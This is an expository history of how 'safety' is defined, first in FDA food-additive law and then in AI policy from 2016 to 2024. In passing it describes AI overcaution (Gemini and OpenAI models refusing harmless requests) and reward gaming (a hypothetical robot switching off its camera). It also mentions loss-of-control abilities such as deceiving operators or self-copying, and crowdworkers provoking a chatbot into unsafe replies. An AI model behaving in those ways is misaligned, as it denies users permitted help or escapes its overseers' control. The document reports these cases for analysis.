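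Suppose rats show no ill effects from a sweetener at 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 5 milligrams per kilogram. An adult who weighs 60 kilograms can consume 300 milligrams a day, and a child who weighs 20 kilograms can consume 100. If a can of soft drink contains 100 milligrams, the adult's limit is three cans a day and the child's is one.

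Officials then compare the limit with the amount people are likely to consume. The Amendment requires them to consider the cumulative effect of the additive and related substances in the diet. If heavy consumers of soft drinks already take in 240 of the adult's 300 milligrams, and using the same sweetener in bread would add another 90, their total intake would exceed the limit. The proposed use would therefore be unsafe, even though the sweetener is no more toxic in bread than in soft drinks.

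The calculation is less exact than it looks. No experiment shows that 100 is the right factor, and with a factor of 50 the adult could drink six cans. The starting dose is also uncertain, because a small study can miss a rare effect. If a dose injures one rat in 200, an experiment with 50 rats has about a 78 per cent chance of finding no injury. The factor of 100 leaves room for such errors, but the resulting daily limit does not give the probability that someone who keeps to it will be harmed.

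### The Delaney clause

The method requires a dose that does no harm, and in the 1950s some witnesses told Congress that medical science could not establish such a dose for substances that cause cancer. Representative James Delaney of New York, who had led a two-year investigation of chemicals in food, wanted to ban such additives outright. The FDA objected that this singled out one disease unnecessarily, because the agency's version of the bill already prohibited any additive whose maker had not shown it to be safe. A House committee approved the bill without Delaney's provision in July 1958. According to the National Research Council's history, the committee added the provision at the last minute, before the House debated the bill in August, apparently to secure his support.

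The Delaney clause bars officials from approving any additive that causes cancer in people or animals who swallow it, or that other appropriate tests show to cause cancer. This applies whatever the dose or the size of the risk to people. George Larrick, the FDA Commissioner, had told the House that the agency's version would require evidence that an additive would not cause cancer in people "under the conditions of use proposed". Delaney's wording did not let Larrick or his successors make that judgment.

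The clause met strong public resistance in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5 per cent saccharin. It was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. The FDA had no authority to weigh saccharin's value to people with diabetes against its risk, but Congress in effect did so that November, when it suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress extended the suspension repeatedly and dropped the label in 2000, after researchers had concluded that the tumours arose through a mechanism particular to rats.

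Three years after the saccharin protests, the Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a law without a Delaney clause. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it chose the lowest level it thought industry could feasibly reach. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case), the Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air. Before lowering the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk.

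Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. He left the agency to decide where in that millionfold range a risk became significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had written the laetrile opinion a year earlier, dissented. He objected that scientists often could not measure such risks, so workers would remain exposed while the agency looked for proof.

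The FDA relied on a similar idea when it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, which had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Both dyes fell under a second Delaney clause, which Congress had enacted for colours in 1960. The agency estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused at most about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the orange dye would almost certainly have caused none. FDA officials invoked the legal principle of *de minimis*, that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

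In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court agreed that the risks were trivial but rejected the approvals, because it found that Congress had allowed no exception. The judges recognised that this could make people less safe, because a manufacturer who had to give up a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, which the clause did not cover.

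Pesticide residues were subject to two different standards. In 1954 Congress had told officials to balance the danger of residues on raw crops against the need for an adequate food supply. The National Research Council found that members of Congress accepted different standards for pesticides and additives because they thought of pesticides as necessary and many additives as optional. A residue in processed food was lawful if it was no more concentrated than the law allowed on the raw crop. Above that level, the law treated it as a food additive, and the Delaney clause applied. For example, if the limit for a pesticide that causes cancer in rats was two parts per million on fresh tomatoes, tomato juice with two parts per million was lawful, but officials could not approve tomato paste with six, however small the risk.

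The Environmental Protection Agency, which had taken over pesticide regulation, tried to permit such residues when the risk was negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a case about four pesticides, another appeals court refused to allow this and left any change to Congress. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, and so from the Delaney clause. It required a reasonable certainty of no harm from all exposures to a pesticide combined. It also added a further tenfold margin to protect infants and children unless reliable data showed a different margin to be safe. With the usual factor of 100, that can mean dividing the animal dose by 1,000.

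The clause still applies to additives and colours. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because the dye had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said at the time that the hormonal mechanism responsible does not occur in humans and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye endangers people. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it.

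Supporters of the clause can reply that risk estimates are fragile. Toxicologists give animals very large doses and infer what very small ones would do to people, and the result depends heavily on the method they choose. A flat prohibition prevents officials from approving a carcinogen by choosing a model that makes the risk look small, but it does not make them act promptly. The FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 on the same animal evidence, yet allowed it in sweets for another 35 years, until consumer groups petitioned for its removal.

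### How companies came to decide for themselves

The Amendment defines a food additive as almost anything that people can reasonably expect to become part of a food or affect its characteristics, including substances from packaging. It excludes any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for its intended use, a category known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"). This exclusion spared officials from reviewing vinegar, baking powder and many common spices. Experts could rely on long experience to judge a substance in use before 1958, but they needed scientific evidence for a newer one.

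A GRAS substance is legally not a food additive, so it does not need approval. Congress based GRAS status on the opinion of qualified experts but did not specify who would determine what those experts thought. A company could therefore decide for itself that a substance was GRAS and start selling it, much as AI developers would later judge the safety of their own models.

On paper, the GRAS test is harder to pass than the test for an additive. The FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that a company relying on science needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as a petition would require. The evidence must also be generally available to experts, which ordinarily means published. A substance does not qualify if experts would need to see a secret study to call it safe. But nobody has to check the company's conclusion before the food is sold.

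A substance's GRAS status applies only to a particular use. The FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola drinks at up to 0.02 per cent. In 2010 it warned four companies that the caffeine in their alcoholic drinks was an unsafe additive, because experts had safety concerns about the combination. The companies stopped distributing the drinks, but the FDA had to find the products and assemble the evidence itself before it could act.

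The agency published a list of GRAS substances soon after 1958 but acknowledged that it could not name them all. The FDA's *History of the GRAS List and SCOGS Reviews* states that the agency made no systematic attempt at the time to evaluate the science on the listed substances. In 1969 the agency removed cyclamate sweeteners from the list because of a link to bladder tumours in rats, and President Nixon ordered a review. Companies could later petition the agency to confirm that a substance was GRAS, but this required a full rulemaking. In 1997 the FDA proposed a simpler voluntary notice, and it had accepted 614 of these for human food by the end of 2015.

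If the FDA finds no problem with a notice, it replies that it has "no questions" about the company's conclusion. In its standard letter, the agency adds that it has not made its own determination and that the company remains responsible for safety. A company that expects a worse answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice.

### The dispute over self-determination

*Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the FDA generally had no information about GRAS conclusions that companies did not report to it, and had not systematically reconsidered GRAS substances since the 1980s. Consumer groups and individuals had filed 11 petitions about substances such as salt and trans fats between 2004 and 2008, and the agency had ruled on the concerns in only one. Manufacturers had for many years used partially hydrogenated oils, the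 main industrial source of trans fats, on their own judgment that the oils were GRAS. The FDA did not make a final finding until 2015 that experts no longer agreed on this. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the agency had addressed only a few of the GAO's criticisms.

Critics also object that companies choose the members of the expert panels they convene to support their conclusions. The FDA issued guidance on bias and conflicts of interest in 2022, but decided not to require GRAS notices to include information about panel members' independence.

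Defenders reply that the exemption changes the procedure but not the standard. *How Food Ingredients Get The Green Light*, from the International Food Information Council (IFIC), an industry-supported organisation, stresses that a GRAS ingredient must meet the same test of reasonable certainty as an additive. The toxicology article *Generally recognized as safe (GRAS)* (2004) describes the outcome as "no better or worse" than the FDA's own and often quicker. Speed is an advantage, particularly for a harmless ingredient that would otherwise wait in a queue. The claim of equal quality is hard to test because the FDA has no complete list of the ingredients that companies approved for themselves. If the critics' complaint is about who applies the standard, keeping its wording the same does little to answer them.

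In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, told the FDA to explore ending self-determination. The agency's August 2026 proposal, also titled *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), is more modest. It would require companies to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, with some exceptions, but they could sell an ingredient before the agency had finished its review. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) that the FDA acknowledges it has no authority to require approval in advance. Failure to notify would not in itself make a food unlawful, and would only affect which substances the agency investigated first.

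Companies with ingredients already on the market would have a year from the rule's effective date to submit a short form giving the substance's name and uses, with proof that it was already on sale. They would not have to submit safety data. The consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) called the proposal an important step forward but said the FDA still wouldn't have complete information on chemicals already in food. CSPI urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would require companies to disclose their safety evidence.

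The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is accepting comments on the proposal until 9 December 2026, and the duty to notify would begin 18 months after a final rule took effect. In *Self-GRAS No More?*, another law firm, AGG, expects a significant legal challenge. FDA officials repeated in October that qualifying substances would remain exempt from approval, according to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026). Only Congress can change that, and Kennedy has asked it for more authority. One bill, described in JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*, would treat unlisted GRAS substances as adulterants, a much stronger penalty than the FDA has proposed.

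### Food and drugs compared

The FDA thus has separate arrangements for drugs, food additives and GRAS substances. The last two share a definition of safety but differ in who applies it and when.

| Question | New drugs | Food additives | GRAS substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Harm to patients, including from relying on a drug that does not work | Harm to health, with a special rule for cancer | The same as for additives |
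| How much risk is tolerable? | As much as the benefits justify | Reasonable certainty of no harm; no additive that causes cancer in people or animals | The same as for additives |
| Do benefits count? | Yes | Not as a reason to accept harm | Not as a reason to accept harm |
| Who must prove it, and how? | The maker, with controlled trials in patients | The maker, usually with animal studies | The company, with evidence that experts generally accept |
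| Who judges? | The FDA, before sale | The FDA, before sale | The company before sale; the FDA afterwards, if it learns of the use |
| What follows from failure? | The maker may not sell the drug | Food containing the additive is adulterated | The substance becomes an unapproved additive, once the FDA acts |

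## Three communities use the word "safety" for AI, 2016 to 2022

Before 2023, no American agency judged AI systems in general as the FDA judges drugs, and no federal statute defined a safe AI system. But three communities were already using the word "safety" for AI. Some machine-learning researchers wanted to prevent accidents and, in the long run, a loss of human control. Online platforms wanted to keep harmful content away from their users. Product engineers and regulators wanted to prevent injuries. A related group of researchers documented discrimination by systems already in use. In October 2022, the White House tried to cover many of these concerns with a single principle.

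### Accidents and loss of control

The worry that machines might escape human control is about as old as AI research. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), who warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might dominate people. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, described what could go wrong if an AI far more capable than humans pursued a badly chosen goal. Two small organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, worked on the same problem, mostly through philosophy and mathematics.

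*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), brought the subject into mainstream machine learning. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and thought that talk of superintelligence often led to imprecise speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. They noted that people often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents.

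Their main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It could cause an accident in five ways:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess. Its designer rewarded it for cleaning and forgot to mention vases.
- It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- It should throw out sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Its designer cannot check every item, so it has to guess from a few corrections.
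- It experiments with mopping, and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The first two problems come from giving the robot the wrong goal, the third from a goal that is impractical to check often, and the last two from the way the robot learns. None has an easy solution. For example, the designer could penalise the robot for every change to its surroundings, but it would then try to stop people from changing anything. She could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but this is a poor baseline if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing could mean dropping it.

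Under this definition, harm counts as an accident only if the designer did not intend it. If a stalker builds software to follow his victim and it works as he intended, the harm is not an accident. Amodei and colleagues listed such abuse among "related problems", along with privacy, fairness and security. They called research on these problems urgent but did not cover it in their paper. The paper was influential, and in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that people in the field still often treat bias and misinformation as marginal to AI safety.

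In this tradition, the potential victims are the people near the system, which could eventually mean everyone. The paper described small accidents as a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge. For evidence, it proposed experiments, such as testing whether a robot avoids traps in a simulated world. It proposed no inspector, so in practice other researchers would judge the results. Much of this evidence came from toy settings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to systems in real use to look for difficulties that the original framework had missed.

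### From content moderation to refusals

Trust and safety is the work that online platforms do to limit abuse and harmful content. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Implementing Safety by Design* describes risks to a platform's users, especially children, and to whole demographic groups or societies that suffer from misinformation. The harm usually comes from what one person says or does to another, and the platform's staff decide what to remove.

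Dave Willner's career shows how this practice reached AI companies. He joined Facebook in 2008, served on its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's biography, *Dave Willner*. He later did similar work at Airbnb, then became OpenAI's first Head of Trust and Safety. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* dates that post to February 2022.

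The technical methods had moved earlier. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes work at Facebook's AI laboratory on a chatbot that had learned to talk, and to use offensive language, from Reddit. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, partly on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments that other researchers had labelled for personal attacks. The classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it classified either as unsafe, the chatbot apologised and said it was not sure what to say, or changed the subject to one of 1,087 approved topics.

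The researchers then paid people to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies, and collected 5,784 conversations. For each unsafe reply, the workers guessed what share of the population would consider it unsafe. "Unsafe" therefore meant roughly "offensive to enough people". The researchers also added safe replies to the training data so that the chatbot learned to give them without a separate filter, which anyone who obtained the model could remove. They recognised that a chatbot which dodged every question would be inoffensive but boring.

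OpenAI adopted a similar filter for GPT-3, the language model it opened to outside developers in June 2020. In *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on the company's forum, an OpenAI employee said that the filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe and erred on the side of caution. *Content-Filter JS code*, a thread in which developers shared their software, describes the "unsafe" label as covering profane and hateful language and anything "NSFW" (not suitable for work). In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a user complained that the filter had flagged a harmless passage in Romanian.

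OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) admits that staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but also encountered spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. By then the company had built its own classifiers to detect violations of its content policy, including erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

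*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a later version of its moderation system. It acknowledges that there was no widely accepted list of undesired content and that the labels were partly subjective. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence under the scheme but may be unobjectionable in a novel. An early version classified the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To measure label quality, the team compared outside workers' labels with those of OpenAI's own auditors, which it treated as correct. OpenAI therefore both wrote the rules and decided whether the outside workers had applied them properly. Besides protecting users, it had to protect its customers, some of whom wanted moderation to reduce the risk to their brands.

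ChatGPT brought this kind of safety to the public. OpenAI (2022) launched it on 30 November 2022 and said the model could "reject inappropriate requests". Human trainers had ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scored replies, then adjusted ChatGPT so that its replies scored higher. OpenAI also used the classifier to warn about or block "certain types of unsafe content", but expected it to miss some and to flag some harmless text.

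The training method had come from research on long-term alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had roots in the worry about losing control of them. John Schulman, who had co-written the 2016 paper on accidents, also worked on ChatGPT. The company now also used the method to train a commercial product to decline requests that broke company rules, and many users came to think of AI safety as polite refusals.

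Refusals were a crude safeguard because they depended on intentions the model inferred from the user's wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model refused one request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge but answered another that sought the same information in more technical language. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training to assess the answer instead. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for compliance with a safety policy that OpenAI still wrote itself. It then multiplied the two scores, so a very helpful answer that seriously broke the policy received zero.

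### Cars, machines and medical devices

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether protective systems work when needed. Its general standard, IEC 61508, starts with a list of hazards. Engineers estimate the risk from each one and decide how reliable the protection has to be, on a scale of four "safety integrity levels". Suppose a boiler has an automatic valve that must open about once a year to prevent an explosion. At level 2, the valve may fail between once in 100 times and once in 1,000, so a dangerous failure would occur once every 100 to 1,000 years on average. Each higher level is ten times as strict.

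ISO 26262 adapts the method to cars. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could regain control. A fault that locks the steering on a motorway rates badly on all three and needs the strictest precautions. The harm in question is physical injury to a driver, passenger, pedestrian or worker. Independent assessors examine failure rates, test results and a documented hazard analysis, and regulators may review the same evidence.

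This method works poorly for AI. A valve fails because a part sticks or breaks, but a car's vision software can miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume even when every component works normally. Another standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road hazards of this kind. Amodei and colleagues admired engineers who had mathematically verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that this was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

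The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk, and the maker of a device in the highest class must provide scientific evidence of safety before selling it (Infection Control Today, 2025). Software that keeps learning after approval fits this system poorly, because the product in use may no longer be the one the FDA examined. The FDA does not review some other AI products at all. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* asks how developers should validate these tools and where hospitals should report problems with them.

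In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) compare AI with vaccines. They point out that even in the desperate early period of the Covid pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. OpenAI released its models in stages and learned from how people used them, an approach it called "iterative deployment". It also tested them before release, but some of the misuse it found afterwards had not featured prominently in its earlier assessments. Rare side effects may likewise not feature prominently in a vaccine maker's early assessments, but the maker must satisfy a regulator before releasing the vaccine.

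### Harm from systems that work as designed

Researchers on discrimination studied people harmed by automated systems in ordinary operation. For example, a police force might use software that decides where to send patrols based on past arrests. Officers make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol, the software counts those arrests as evidence of crime, and it sends the officers back. The software is working normally and the police may be satisfied with it, but residents get more police attention than the crime rate justifies. Similar problems arise when software helps choose job applicants or borrowers.

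The evidence here includes comparisons of how a system treats different groups, and testimony from people it has affected. Researchers looked to civil-rights law, and so to courts and agencies that already dealt with discrimination. They also worried that attention would go elsewhere. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and read policy documents. The surveyed researchers preferred to define AI by what a system does, whereas the documents tended to compare machines with human thought and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that the human comparison best suits hypothetical future machines and could lead regulators to overlook software already in use.

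### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022, set out five principles for automated systems. The first was "Safe and Effective Systems", a phrase familiar from drug law. The other four were protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. An accompanying White House handbook, *Safe and Effective Systems*, illustrated the first principle with six cases.

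| Case | Harm | Who would already have called it a safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| A model for predicting sepsis, used in hundreds of hospitals, performed worse than its maker claimed | Unreliable predictions, and so many false alarms that staff tired of them | Medical-device regulators |
| Stalkers used a device meant for finding lost items | Victims were followed | Trust and safety teams |
| Apps made fake nude images of real people | Damage to victims' work, relationships and health | Trust and safety teams |
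| A platform's moderation software removed posts by Black users who were criticising racism | Lost speech | Few people; researchers on discrimination would have objected to it |
| Policing software kept sending officers to the same neighbourhoods | Unwarranted police attention | Few people, though accident researchers might recognise a badly chosen goal |
| Cameras in delivery vans blamed drivers for other motorists' mistakes | Lost bonuses | Hardly anyone |

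The moderation case is awkward for the platforms' idea of safety, because software meant to protect users had harmed some of them. The van drivers lost only money, so Fearnley and Habli's complaint that "safety" has stretched well beyond physical injury applies to their case, although the drivers could answer that a faulty product had cost them pay.

The accident researchers' concerns appeared only indirectly in the Blueprint. Officials wanted developers to look for unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use", which could include a robot that disables its own camera. But none of the six cases involved mass deaths or a loss of human control, and the Blueprint left national security largely to other safeguards. Wang concludes that the Blueprint drew on conventional safety science, with its idea of acceptable risk, and that the fear of human extinction has a separate history.

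The handbook gave fairly demanding answers to most of the questions a safety standard must settle. Developers would test a system before release, in conditions close to actual use, and compare it with existing practice. For example, if nurses detect 80 of every 100 cases of sepsis, software that detects 70 should not replace them. Independent evaluators, including journalists and outside auditors, would have access to the system, and one possible outcome would be not releasing it. Officials cited car regulation as proof that strict rules and innovation can coexist, and praised its "independent evaluation", although American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator tests a sample and can order recalls.

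The Blueprint was non-binding and, by its own disclaimer, was not US government policy, while the European Union was already negotiating a binding AI law. According to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), officials expected enforcement to happen sector by sector, with the health department handling medical AI and the housing department investigating discrimination in housing. This plan relied on the agencies' existing powers and suited a sepsis model better than a general-purpose chatbot, which belonged to no particular sector. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint was published.

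## Governments adopt AI safety as a policy goal, 2023 to 2024

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments had put "AI safety" into the names of an international summit and two public institutes. Use of the phrase in English-language news rose sharply soon after the release, according to a timeline in *AI safety* (2024), on the blog Making Science Public. The British government acted first. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts that Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, without changing its purpose. The final name referred to a benefit, safety, instead of a type of model, and people soon disagreed about what safety included.

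### The Bletchley summit and the British institute

Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), first mentions risks in housing, employment, health and justice, and calls fairness, privacy, bias mitigation and several other concerns "critically important". It then places "particular safety risks" at the frontier, meaning mainly general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. It describes these risks as deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

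Governments with quite different worries could therefore sign, although the joint work that followed concerned frontier AI. Signing committed them to little, because the declaration sets no tolerable level of risk, requires no tests, and allows countries' approaches to differ.

Britain launched its institute the same week. The official announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (UK Government), promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it called the most unlikely. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Government, 2023), divides the early work into four areas:

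- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, for example in hacking or biology
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself

The list includes a wide range of harms, but the paper leaves open most of the other questions about a safety standard. The institute was not a regulator. It would not label any system "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its founders had a good reason for this restraint. They doubted that tests could find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked, and government approval based on weak tests could mislead people. But without government approval, the developer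 still decided whether its model was safe enough to sell.

### Harris asks who is at risk

On 1 November, the day before she joined the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on the future of AI at the American embassy in London (Harris, 2023). She agreed that AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats, which people called existential because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether harms to individuals were also existential for the people affected, such as an elderly man removed from his health plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, or a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that any definition of AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

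Wang thinks the speech's question, "safety for whom?", challenged the summit's framing. People discussing human extinction have little reason to ask who in particular gets hurt, because everyone is a potential victim, but when ordinary software does harm, it harms particular people, often those who are already badly off.

Harris used "existential" in two senses. A wrongful conviction can ruin a man's life without threatening human survival, and she did not say how a safety agency with limited staff should divide its time between the two kinds of harm. Her argument about the word "safe" was stronger, because a government that promises its citizens safe AI can hardly exclude the imprisoned father's case from that promise.

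### Executive Order 14110

Harris was also promoting an executive order (a president's instruction to federal agencies) that President Biden had signed two days earlier. *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that, according to Biden's then deputy chief of staff, a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue machine had added to the president's worries about AI. The order covered much more than rogue machines, and gave over 50 federal bodies more than 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

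The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out eight principles. The first, that AI must be "safe and secure", stresses testing, national security dangers such as biotechnology and cyberattacks, and labels for AI-generated content. The other seven concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership. On a strict reading, therefore, the order treats discrimination and job losses as separate from safety. But its title covers all eight, and Wang read it as extending safety to everything from civil rights to biosecurity. The order defines 33 terms or pairs of terms, including "watermarking" and "omics", but does not define "safe".

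Biden needed a coalition to carry out the order and protect it from his successor, though not to sign it. The order's breadth helped, because a trade union could find collective bargaining in it, a civil-rights group could find the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a biosecurity specialist could find tests for dangerous abilities. Wang describes "safety" here as a boundary object, like the specimens in the Berkeley museum. The large AI developers also supported the order, while smaller technology entrepreneurs opposed it, according to *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (The Star, 2025).

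Some of this support was weak, and few people had a reason to defend the whole order. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, criticised the order's length but would not name anything harmful in it, and said he strongly agreed with parts of it.

The breadth of the term also made it harder to say what the new US AI Safety Institute was for. Harris had announced that it would create rigorous standards for testing models. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a Semafor article, describes a mandate that ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the institute "focused on national security". *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (Council on Foreign Relations) credits the institute with speeding up trustworthy innovation and preventing misuse.

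### Reporting duties for the largest models

The order's main requirement for private developers was much narrower than its title suggested. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

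Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a provisional test. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

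Developers had to describe their training plans, their security measures and who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). They also had to submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Those results had to include any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or replicate itself.

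The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would require them to report every quarter. The department estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models in use fell below the original computing threshold. The facial recognition system in Harris's example of a jailed young father would almost certainly have fallen far below it too.

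The legal basis also narrowed what safety could mean. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The department therefore argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents, and that enemies could use them to develop weapons. Officials would have found it much harder to justify questions about a chatbot's effect on teenagers on national defence grounds.

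Developers had to report their test results, but the reporting provisions set no pass mark and, unlike the FDA's rules for new drugs, gave officials no power to block a release. The companies' answers were confidential, so the public learned little. The order led to a tougher standard for the government's own software. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that a White House directive required federal agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them.

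### The Gemini images

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people. Some users who asked for historical figures got people of the wrong race, including Black versions of America's founding fathers. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature within weeks, as *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports. Senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

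Google said it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense (quoted in The Decoder, 2024). It said the model had also become more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests as sensitive. Both mistakes grew out of efforts to prevent harm, and the second resembles the crude refusals that OpenAI later tried to train out of its models.

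The affair soon reached Congress. On 2 March, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Google's parent company about how it had built Gemini (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). The committee was already investigating whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with Big Tech" to censor Americans. It now cited reports that the Biden White House might have influenced the model.

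Google attributed Gemini's images to its own tuning, and Biden's order did not restrict speech. The order did direct agencies to guard against discrimination by AI, which made official pressure easier to suspect, but such a general instruction is poor evidence that anyone in government shaped the images. The critics had a better complaint against Google itself. A few employees had decided what sort of people a picture should show, and their choice had reached every user at once and produced false history. Anyone who disliked such choices could now call AI safety a form of censorship. That charge has some force against rules on content, but very little against testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

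### The argument over a broad definition

Albergotti's article appeared on 8 March, the same week that a committee of White House advisers held a panel on what AI safety should include. One attendee feared that the broad definition combined political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as bioweapons, and that conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

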